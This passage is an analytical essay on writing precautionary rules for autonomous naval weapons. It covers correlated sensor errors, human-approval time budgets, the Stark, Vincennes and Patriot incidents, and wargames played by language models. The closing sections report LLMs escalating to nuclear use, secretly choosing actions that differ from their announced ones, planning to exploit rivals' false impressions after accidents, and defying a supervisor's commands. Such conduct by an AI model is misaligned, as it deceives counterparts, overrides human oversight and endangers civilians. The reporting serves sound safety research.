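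Taking a vote among models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

Software that labels radar contacts is more like an image classifier than a language model answering legal questions, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that correlated errors were less widespread among image classifiers than among language models. None of these results gives the captain a number for the table, so her navy would have to run both sensors on the same harmless traffic and count how often they fail together. With 10,000 harmless tracks, the first sensor would give about 100 false alarms. The second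 would repeat about one of them if the two were independent, so ten repeats would plainly suggest that they are not. The navy should include bad weather and jamming in the trial, because sensors that fail separately in clear weather may fail together in a storm.

Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and a heat-sensing camera, are less likely to share a fault. But if both feed the same labelling program, it can mislabel the object from both sensors' data.

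### Voting on whether to retaliate

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to a larger decision. In its scenario, four allied states jointly own a deterrent, which no real alliance does today, and each uses its own information to vote on whether to retaliate for an apparent attack. Like a sensor, the voting rule can make two kinds of error. It can fail to trigger retaliation for a real attack, or trigger retaliation for one that never happened. Punishing the wrong country also counts as the second kind.

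Suppose that each member votes to retaliate 85 per cent of the time after a real attack and 5 per cent of the time when there has been none. Aambø's formulas then give these chances:

| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Requiring more votes reduces the risk of escalation by mistake, but it also weakens deterrence. In the model, a hostile state attacks if its expected gain is greater than its expected loss from retaliation. When two votes are enough, attacking is worthwhile only if the gain from an unanswered attack is more than 80 times the loss from retaliation. When all four must agree, a gain 1.1 times the loss is enough.

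Aambø chooses the rule with the highest Youden's *J*, which is the chance of justified retaliation minus the chance of mistaken retaliation. That rule requires two votes. Across 13 assumptions about how well the members judge, it leads to retaliation after 92 per cent of real attacks on average and in 12 per cent of cases without an attack.

Few governments would accept that second figure for nuclear weapons. Youden's *J* gives equal weight to a one-point rise in mistaken retaliation and a one-point fall in justified retaliation, and it ignores how rare attacks are. If one apparent attack in 1,000 is real and the losses are the same as for the frigate, with *M* at 100 and *F* at 1,010, the expected loss per incident is about 14 with two votes, 0.5 with three and 0.05 with four, so unanimity is now the best rule. That result assumes that the number of attacks stays the same, but requiring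 unanimity could weaken deterrence and lead to more of them. If it made attacks about ten times as common, unanimity would lose its advantage over three votes.

Aambø's model also assumes that the four members judge independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. If one mistaken report reached all four, their agreement would be weak evidence, like agreement between two sensors running the same program. The captain also has to decide before the object arrives, whereas retaliation can sometimes wait until investigators have established who attacked. The model is therefore most useful to her navy as a reminder that a stricter threshold can change how often attacks happen.

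### Deciding without a known probability

Nobody has measured *e*, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Barrett and colleagues use a standard formula for events that have never happened. After *n* cases without the event, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If historians found three comparable cases in which one nuclear power mistakenly shot down another's aircraft, and none led to catastrophe, the limit would be 63 per cent. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 such cases, all without catastrophe.

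Barrett and colleagues had the same trouble estimating the chance that leaders would launch missiles on a mistaken warning during a crisis. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), they found no applicable historical case, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They give a final estimate of 0.0002 to 0.07 for the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and advise readers to give more weight to such ranges than to any single value.

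A navy could estimate its own range for *e* by splitting it into stages. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes this method, in which analysts multiply together the probabilities of each event given the ones before it. The staff might guess a 20 per cent chance that the coastal state believes the shot was deliberate, 20 per cent that it then retaliates, 25 per cent that the fighting spreads and 10 per cent that somebody uses a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives an *e* of 1 in 1,000. If each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, *e* could be anywhere from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 63. The threshold, ignoring escalation after a missed attack, would then lie between 42 and 99.4 per cent.

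Across this wide range, one alarm (*p* = 9 per cent) is always too little and three independent alarms (*p* = 99.9 per cent) are always enough. The captain's decision depends on the true value of *e* only when there are two alarms, so the staff can concentrate on that case.

The staff could assume the worst case, as in maximin and, in a different way, Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle. With *e* at 1 in 100, the threshold is 99 per cent, and two alarms are not enough to justify firing. But the staff must then assume the worst case for a missed attack as well. If *m* is also 1 in 100, the threshold drops to just under 50 per cent and the captain should fire.

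Break-even values are more informative. Instead of estimating *e*, the staff work out how large it would have to be to change the decision:

| Evidence of an attack | Fire only if *e* is below |
|---|---|
| One alarm | No value is low enough |
| Two alarms, with the second sensor repeating 10% of the first one's false alarms | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Two independent alarms | About 1 in 1,030 |
| Three independent alarms | About 1 in 10 |

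An admiral who cannot estimate *e* may still be confident that it is below 1 in 10, in which case three independent alarms are enough. For two alarms, the break-even value is uncomfortably close to the staff's guess, so it is better to ask how much more likely a mistaken shot is to lead to catastrophe than a missed attack. If the risk of catastrophe makes up most of the expected harm from both errors, the captain should fire on two independent alarms unless the mistaken shot is about ten times as likely to lead to one. People who know the coastal state can at least debate that ratio without having to judge how bad a nuclear war would be.

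The captain may also be able to wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who can warn her superiors of an attack now or gather more signals first. She should weigh what the new information might change against the time her superiors need to respond. Suppose that *e* is 1 in 10,000 and both of the captain's alarms have sounded. Firing at once has an expected loss of about 10, because there is a 9 per cent chance that the object is harmless. If an interceptor's camera could identify the object with certainty, waiting for the picture would be better as long as the delay gave a real attack less than an 11 per cent chance of getting through. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, waiting is better if the delay leaves almost any chance of stopping a real attack.

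The absence of a signal can also be informative. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the weeks before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when the Japanese fleet stopped using its radios. They find that this silence was quite informative, but analysts at the time misread it. In the strait, a patrol aircraft with a faulty transponder can usually still answer a radio call, so an object that leaves several calls unanswered is more likely to be a drone. The silence is not conclusive, because the fault that disabled the transponder might have disabled the radio too.

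The costs in the formula are also open to dispute. By setting direct harm at 10 and a missed attack at 100, the captain's navy has valued a foreign aircrew at a tenth of its own losses. The coastal state would choose other numbers. Blanchard and colleagues want an open forum of everyone concerned to decide how much risk from autonomous weapons is tolerable, but concede that it is difficult to determine who should take part. No such forum will meet during a crisis, but the navy can at least fix its costs, like its standard of evidence, before the ship sails and have its ministry approve them.

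Headquarters can do these calculations in advance and send the captain the threshold as a number of independent confirmations. Two might be enough when there is no warning sign, but if a sign raises *e*, the order might require a third from a different kind of sensor, such as the interceptor's camera.

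## Choosing the response, and the objection that caution paralyses command

The slow object heading for the convoy has triggered sign E on the captain's list, so the order has to specify her response. Holding fire is one of the most drastic responses, though most people think of it first, and she has milder ones to try before it.

### Six responses

For the frigate, the possible responses run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

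| Response | What it prevents | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a superior | Acting on something that headquarters knows to be wrong | Time, if she must wait for an answer |
| Require a second sensor | Shots at objects that do not exist or that one sensor has mislabelled | The convoy, if only one sensor can see the attacker |
| Narrow the area or the target types | Automatic shots at anything outside the limits | The convoy, to attackers outside the limits |
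| Require human approval | Mistakes that an officer can recognise, and repeated shots caused by one fault | Seconds that a fast missile may not allow |
| Hold fire | Every mistaken shot | The convoy, to every real attack |
| Withdraw | Further encounters in the strait | The merchant ships left behind |

Telling a superior has almost no downside if the captain can keep acting while she reports. Ordering her to wait for a reply is riskier, because the link may be poor. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot air-defence battery in the 2003 Iraq war could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.

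Narrowing the target types can separate easy cases from hard ones. The captain could let the interceptors fire autonomously only at objects moving faster than 200 metres per second. That would spare slow patrol aircraft and leave slow drones to an officer.

Human approval also limits the damage from a fault. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that without a person to stop it, a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type might have the same fault.

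Withdrawing takes hours, so it can't help with an object ten kilometres away. It ranks last among the frigate's responses because the frigate has ships to protect. An underwater drone following a missile submarine could lose very little by turning away, so the drafter needs a separate ranking for each class of system.

### Why a strong rule can forbid everything

Critics who say that precaution paralyses command make two different objections. The military objection is that a captain has only seconds to decide. Sunstein objects to the logic of precaution, and his objection would apply even if she had a week.

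A rule against any choice that could lead to catastrophic escalation forbids both firing and holding fire, as Steel's consistency test showed. It also forbids milder responses, because asking for approval uses up time and even a report to headquarters could alarm someone into retaliating early. The rule therefore forbids every response in the table, as well as doing nothing.

The objection is weaker when it is fairly clear which choice is preventive, as in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which uses the precautionary principle to argue that states must regulate AI. In the strait, however, both shooting and holding fire could count as preventive.

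The best reply is to compare all the responses by the same standard of evidence. This comparison already favours having an officer approve a shot at the slow object. If the object has also ignored several radio calls, the captain has some specific evidence of an attack, which counts against holding fire until the object has passed. If the evidence is equally good on both sides, the rule requires nothing. This may be disappointing in a hard case, but she remains free to act under her navy's ordinary rules on self-defence.

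Limiting the rule to catastrophic harm also stops it from adding a prohibition for every small danger, but the limit doesn't help when a missed attack could also end in nuclear war. The captain then still has to compare the evidence.

Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the strong version of the rule but is much weaker against the version here. But a drafter who adopts this version can no longer claim that precaution makes weighing unnecessary.

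### The case for speed

Soon after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in 1987, Pentagon officials explained why a warship cannot wait. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, one says of a missile fired from 11 miles away, "There's not enough time." Another says that a crew at war, or one that suspects an attack, destroys the aircraft before it can fire.

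Serving commanders now make a similar case for AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 campaign against Iran, said that AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", Arab News reports. Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that competition with China has made speed look necessary for survival and hesitation look like a strategic weakness. Filler adds that restraint has moral drawbacks too, because a commander who rejects a more precise and tightly limited AI system in favour of a slower or less discriminating human process accepts harm she could have avoided.

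This is a serious argument, but it applies better to processing data than to firing. If new software labels a contact in two seconds when the old software took ten, the officer gains eight seconds to check the label. Her navy could instead use those seconds to fire sooner, but that is a separate decision. Cooper was describing faster processing, and he also said that humans would make the final decisions, so his statement doesn't support removing human approval.

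It is also easier to show that decisions were faster than to show that they were smarter. During the same campaign, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, and the United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in the strike.

### A time budget for one missile

Whether approval takes too long depends on the missile. The figures here are illustrative. The frigate detects a missile at 25 kilometres. Its radar and software need 10 seconds to track and label the missile, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it. The interceptor must hit it at least two kilometres away so that the debris does not reach the ships. A well-drilled officer takes 20 seconds to approve, which is faster than the 30 seconds assumed in earlier examples.

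| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after | 83 s | 31 s |
| Is two kilometres away after | 77 s | 29 s |
| First hit without approval | 25 s, in time | 25 s, just in time |
| First hit with approval | 45 s, in time | 45 s, 16 s too late |

The officer has ample time to approve a shot at the slower missile, but not at the faster one. Approval is possible only for missiles travelling at up to about 510 metres per second. Detection distance matters just as much as speed. If the slower missile flew so low that the radar first saw it at 12 kilometres, the interceptor would have 33 seconds to hit it, which is too short to allow for approval. For the officer to approve a shot at the faster missile, the radar would need to detect it at 38 kilometres.

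Even when approval fits, it has a cost, because it uses time in which the frigate could have tried again after a miss. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and the crew needs five seconds to see whether it has hit. Against the slower missile, the results are:

| Order | Attempts possible | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 3 | 0.8% |
| One approval for the target | 2 | 4% |
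| Approval for each shot | 1 | 20% |

This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may be optimistic if jamming caused the first miss. Still, the wording of the order matters. "An officer must approve each shot" is a natural way to write it, but against this missile that rule is five times as dangerous as "an officer must approve each target".

The frigate could also launch first and let the officer recall the interceptor before it hits. This saves an attempt, but gives her only 15 seconds to object, and the coastal state may see the launch as an attack.

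### USS Stark

Three well-known cases show how the responses work in practice. None was a confrontation between nuclear powers, so a rule limited to catastrophic escalation would not strictly have applied, but the cases are still useful for judging the responses.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the Stark was on patrol in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) has released with its opinions blacked out, gives the sequence almost minute by minute:

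- 20:58: The ship's radar detects an Iraqi fighter.
- 21:03: With the fighter 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to send a standard warning. The officer in charge answers, "No, wait."
- 21:05: The fighter turns towards the ship, and nobody in the control room notices.
- 21:07: The fighter launches its first missile.
- 21:08: The crew radios the fighter for the first time. It launches a second missile.
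- 21:09: Both missiles hit. Thirty-seven sailors die.

The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby throughout, and the crew never fired a weapon. The captain was in his cabin, and nobody had told him that the radar had detected the fighter.

The Stark's crew were not under orders to wait, although the attack looks like a clear example of a crew losing a fight through caution. Under the rules, commanders were to take graduated action, starting with a radio call and continuing if there was no answer. The rules also stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The investigation concluded that the ship's systems could have defended her without her taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

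Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked it to identify itself when it was 39 miles away, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the fighter, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. None of this harmed anyone, and the fighter never turned towards the ship.

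A precautionary rule that made these steps compulsory at set distances would probably have helped the Stark. The crew would have called the fighter four minutes before it fired, and since the attack was a mistake, the pilot might have realised his error. A rule that only told the crew to avoid escalation could have made things worse. The Naval Institute article suggests that worry about rashly shooting down a friendly aircraft may already have made American crews slow to recognise a threat.

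Destroying the fighter before it fired, as the Pentagon official recommended, would have been a poor general policy. The Iraqi air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships. Its aircraft passed over American warships every day, and none had attacked one before the Stark.

### USS Vincennes

After the attack on the USS Stark, the US Navy revised its rules to emphasise that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner with 290 people on board.

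The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes comments on the findings by General George Crist, the regional commander. He calculated that 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

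The captain did take some precautions. One of his officers asked to engage the aircraft when it was 20 miles away, but the captain held off because the ship had detected no electronic signals confirming it was a fighter. No confirmation came, but he fired anyway when the aircraft was about nine miles away. He had waited for a second source of evidence without a clear rule for what its absence would mean. An order that requires a second sensor needs to include that rule.

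By then a crew member had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking it, although the screen in front of him showed the correct altitude.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true altitude. He also argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle.

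Crowe is right about that, but a precautionary rule could specify in advance one piece of data to check. For example, it could require the officer who recommends firing to read the target's altitude from the screen himself, which would take a few seconds of the final minute. This might not have saved the airliner, since the captain also believed that the aircraft was ignoring his warnings, but it would have removed the most alarming false report.

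The frigate's list would have needed a change to help here. Flight 655 was inside a 20-mile-wide commercial air corridor, but three or four miles from its centre line. Sign E covers only objects within two kilometres of a usual route, so it would have been absent if the charting software had treated the centre line as the route. The drafter should measure from the edge of the corridor or use a much wider band.

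The ship's crew also assumed hostility by default, initially designating the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe wrote that the captain could suspect it of taking part in the gunboat attack "until proved otherwise". With under a minute left, the airliner's crew had little chance to prove otherwise.

### The Patriot batteries

On 24 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. According to Scharre, the software had misidentified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft had failed. An operator gave the human approval that the battery needed to fire.

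The Army then kept its Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic firing, Scharre reports. Nine days later, one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready so that it could respond. But its firing mode was still automatic, so it fired immediately. The operator either did not know about the setting or had forgotten it. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot, and investigators never fully established why it headed for that aircraft.

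The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention the standby order, so that detail depends on Scharre's account, which drew on work by Army researchers. The summary confirms that the battery had classified its target as a ballistic missile.

If Scharre's account is right, the standby order failed because it changed the battery's readiness but left the more dangerous setting, automatic firing, on. The hold on firing lapsed as soon as somebody had a reason to prepare for an attack, which was when the crew most needed protection from a mistake. Turning off automatic firing would have been a better precaution, because a battery brought to ready would still have waited for approval. The frigate's order should likewise specify which setting the interceptors return to when the captain lifts a hold on firing, normally the one that requires approval.

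Warning sign F, which covers conditions not included in a system's trials, might also have applied, because the interference may have come from Patriot radars that crews had set up in a non-standard way. If the Army had recorded the arrangements it had tested, it could have required a second sensor wherever the batteries were arranged differently.

### When approval is a formality

The Tornado's crew died even though the battery required human approval. An internal Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained them to trust the software. That training made some sense for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

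The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training. The changes to displays and training are essential. An extra control would not have saved the Tornado, because the operator could already refuse and had no good reason to.

The same weakness appears in the reported 20-second checks of AI-selected targets in Gaza, and on the Vincennes, where an experienced officer accepted a shouted report. Filler warns that operators may also be blamed for a system when they have no practical way to intervene. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI can make people feel less responsible for mistakes, which can make them more willing to use force.

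An approval that has become a formality still takes 20 seconds. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how often the officer catches a mistake and how many of the contacts are real attacks. Suppose the software labels 1,000 contacts as missiles flying at 300 metres per second, but some are really jets. If an officer must approve each target separately, 4 per cent of the real missiles get through, compared with 0.8 per cent without approval.

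| Real missiles among 1,000 contacts | Jets saved if the officer catches half the mistakes | Jets saved if she catches one mistake in 20 | Extra missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (a tense peace) | 455 | About 45 | 3 |
| 900 (open war) | 50 | 5 | 29 |

In a tense peace, requiring an officer's approval saves many more aircraft than it loses ships, even if the officer is careless. In open war, it loses more ships than it saves aircraft unless the officer catches nearly a third of the mistakes. This simple count treats a lost jet and a missile hit as equally bad, and ignores real missiles that the officer wrongly rejects. It still suggests that the approval requirement should depend on the state of the conflict, and that a navy should measure how many mistakes its officers catch, which it could do by inserting wrong labels into ordinary drills without warning and counting the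 refusals.

Giving the officer something to check besides the label helps only if she is willing to refuse. The order should therefore protect her career if she refuses in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

### Deciding the default in advance

A time limit prevents approval from dragging on until the missile arrives, but the order must also specify what happens if nobody has decided by then. Otherwise, the weapon's current setting will determine the outcome, as it did with the second Patriot battery.

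The navy can turn the time limit into a distance on the captain's screen. With the same figures as before, an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target and must hit it two kilometres away. The last useful moment to launch against a missile at 300 metres per second is therefore when it is 6.5 kilometres away. Orders for three kinds of object might look like this:

| Object | Decide by | Time from detection | Response before the limit | If nobody has decided |
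|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, detected at 10 km | 2.75 km | 145 s | Call by radio, look with a camera, then approve or refuse | Hold fire |
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 6.5 km | 62 s | Check the altitude and a second sensor, then approve or refuse | Fire if it has met the threshold |
| 800 m/s, detected at 25 km | 14 km | 14 s | No approval; sensors must agree | Fire if it has met the threshold |

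The threshold here is the number of independent confirmations headquarters has set in advance. The default for the slow object is to hold fire because it is the most likely of the three to have a crew. If the officer has not decided after 145 seconds, something has probably gone wrong on the ship. Holding fire leaves a tanker exposed to a slow drone, and a government that could not accept losing the tanker would choose a different default.

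The third row has no human approval, so someone must exercise caution earlier by limiting when the captain may use that setting, as with the Phalanx's automatic mode. Filler argues that as people become too slow to intervene, responsibility moves to those who write the rules and authorise the systems. Here that means the staff who chose the defaults and the minister who approved them, and the order should name these people.

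## Testing the rule in wargames and simulated crises

The staff who chose the frigate's defaults can calculate how many seconds an approval takes, but they can't calculate what a tired officer will do in that time. A navy can study this in a wargame, in which people make the decisions of commanders or governments in an invented conflict, and umpires or a computer work out the consequences. In some recent games, language models have replaced the people. None of the experiments below gave a ship's crew a precautionary rule, but they offer some guidance on how to write and test one.

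### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an exploratory wargame whose players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. A coastal state that learned the frigate's captain had switched her interceptors to automatic could likewise take it as a threat, even if she meant it only as a safety measure. The order should therefore treat the switch as a step that might escalate the crisis, even if the interceptors never fire.

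A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower systems. To find that out, researchers have to run the same crisis more than once and change one thing. RAND researchers Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison for ground combat in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how different kinds of AI-enabled vehicle would perform, but they studied fighting ability rather than escalation.

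CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a controlled experiment on escalation. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the government of a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers scripted the rival to escalate over three rounds, ending with conventional strikes on targets that included early-warning radars. They randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far the rival had built AI into its forces.

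The two groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly. In the last round, however, the players who knew little about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, and this difference was statistically significant. They argued that hitting harder would prevent a wider war.

The finding about nuclear risk is weak evidence that ignorance of a rival's AI makes no difference, because the groups were so small. Suppose three of 15 players in one group and seven of 14 in the other had chosen a drastic option. The second group would have chosen it more than twice as often, yet the difference would not be significant on a standard test. CSIS acknowledges that the experiment needs more players. The experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, not the advice they received from their own, so it does not show how an AI recommendation changes what an officer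 does.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, another wargame study, concludes that vulnerability to cyber attack encourages governments to delegate authority in advance or to automate. A captain who fears losing her radio link might similarly switch her interceptors to automatic. Jamming could also take the interceptors outside the conditions they were tested in, which is warning sign F on her list. A test of the order should therefore include a failing radio link, because that is when she will be most tempted to disobey.

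### Five language models as governments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced all the human players with language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 one-day turns. Every turn, each copy wrote its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

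They scored every action for escalation. De-escalation counts as −2, the status quo as 0, posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violent escalation as 28 and nuclear escalation as 60. A country that postured once and made one violent attack in a day would therefore score 32. These are the averages for the neutral situation, with violent and nuclear escalation as shares of all actions:

| Model | Average score | Violent, non-nuclear | Nuclear |
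|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so probably nobody would deploy it as it was.

The average score is a poor guide to catastrophic escalation because the scale treats 15 acts of posturing as equal to one nuclear attack. Llama 2 Chat had the lowest average but sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high without any violent acts. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, although GPT-4-Base launched nuclear attacks over 30 times as often. A navy that tested its order with a single escalation score could also miss catastrophic outcomes, so it should report each kind of outcome separately.

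Rivera and colleagues also found that in some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in one turn, and they could not easily predict when this would happen. Headquarters therefore shouldn't assume that a model that gave moderate advice in the morning will still do so in the afternoon.

The researchers call their work a proof of concept. The descriptions gave some countries conflicting aims even in the neutral situation, and different instructions might have changed the results. The models are also several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that a 2025 study by Xu and others found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

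The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 simulation of a Taiwan Strait crisis in which the human team was proactive and sometimes aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. Drafters therefore need to consider that software's advice might lead a captain to wait too long, as well as to fire.

### Deadlines and accidents

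In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a harder crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from an escalation ladder based on the one devised by Herman Kahn. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. Nuclear signalling started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850 and strategic nuclear war at 1,000.

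Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak level was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended performances and in all eight with a deadline, counting each side separately when it played itself.

A navy that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it very restrained. Any model that advises officers in a crisis should therefore be tested under a countdown. The navy should also record how much time the model had, so that sign F can cover unfamiliar time pressure as well as unfamiliar weather.

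Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because he built each deadline into one of them. In one scenario with a deadline, a regime's survival was at stake, which might lead a model to take desperate measures even with unlimited time. The effect is large and appeared in several scenarios, but the sample of 14 performances is small.

Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in strategic nuclear war because of accidents built into the simulation. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player had chosen, and only that player was told it was an accident. At those odds, a side that takes ten nuclear-level actions has a 40 to 80 per cent chance of at least one accident.

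Payne chose the odds, so this doesn't show that real accidents are as common, but it does show why a rule should leave a margin short of the outcome it is meant to prevent. If an interceptor that loses its navigation signal can drift five kilometres, an order to keep it 30 kilometres from a nuclear site guarantees a distance of only 25.

Some models planned to exploit the false impressions that the accidents had created. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more willing to take risks, and decided to take advantage of that. To correct any such impression, the frigate's order should include a prewritten explanation for the captain to send as soon as she realises she has fired in error.

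At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. A navy that lets such a model suggest responses should check whether it ever suggests withdrawing.

But Payne's rules gave a player who valued winning good reason to escalate. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Under these rules, a strategic nuclear strike could count as a victory. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline.

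War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which two AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they concede that they cannot tell whether goals, free-form moves or something else explains why their results differ from Payne's.

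Their hypothesis is still worth testing on the frigate's software. A hurried planner could easily type "get every ship through the strait" when the objective is "get every ship through the strait without starting a war." The order should specify the wording, and a trial should compare the two versions.

### Instructions that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to calm a model down. They used Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, that had little safety training. They changed either its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, or its instructions. Each version ran ten times:

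| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Write down how to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The most useful finding for a drafter is that background information about escalation made little difference, while making the model work through de-escalation before it acted cut the score by more than half. An order that only reminds officers about escalation might likewise be less effective than one that gives them something specific to do. Officers may respond differently from a small language model, so this is only a reason to test both kinds of order on them.

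The model used nuclear weapons about six times in ten games without any changes, and never in ten games with the de-escalation instruction. This is encouraging, but by the formula Barrett and colleagues use for events that have not happened, the second result is still consistent with a chance of nuclear use of up to 26 per cent per game.

Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, as they acknowledge, so a model that surrendered on the first day would have scored very well. Similarly, if a test set in the strait counted wrongful engagements but not missed attacks, the order "never fire" would always score best. They did not vary the deadline either, so their results don't show whether the de-escalation instruction would have restrained GPT-5.2 in the last turn of Payne's game.

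### What text games say about weapons

Sceptics object that these results reveal little about fielded weapons. An interceptor has a sensor, a classifier and a few settings; it does not read a description of a crisis and choose between a trade agreement and a nuclear strike. Panda and Reddie (2026) add in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how odd people are. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also notes that Payne's scenarios were extreme and that he did not use the companies' top-tier models.

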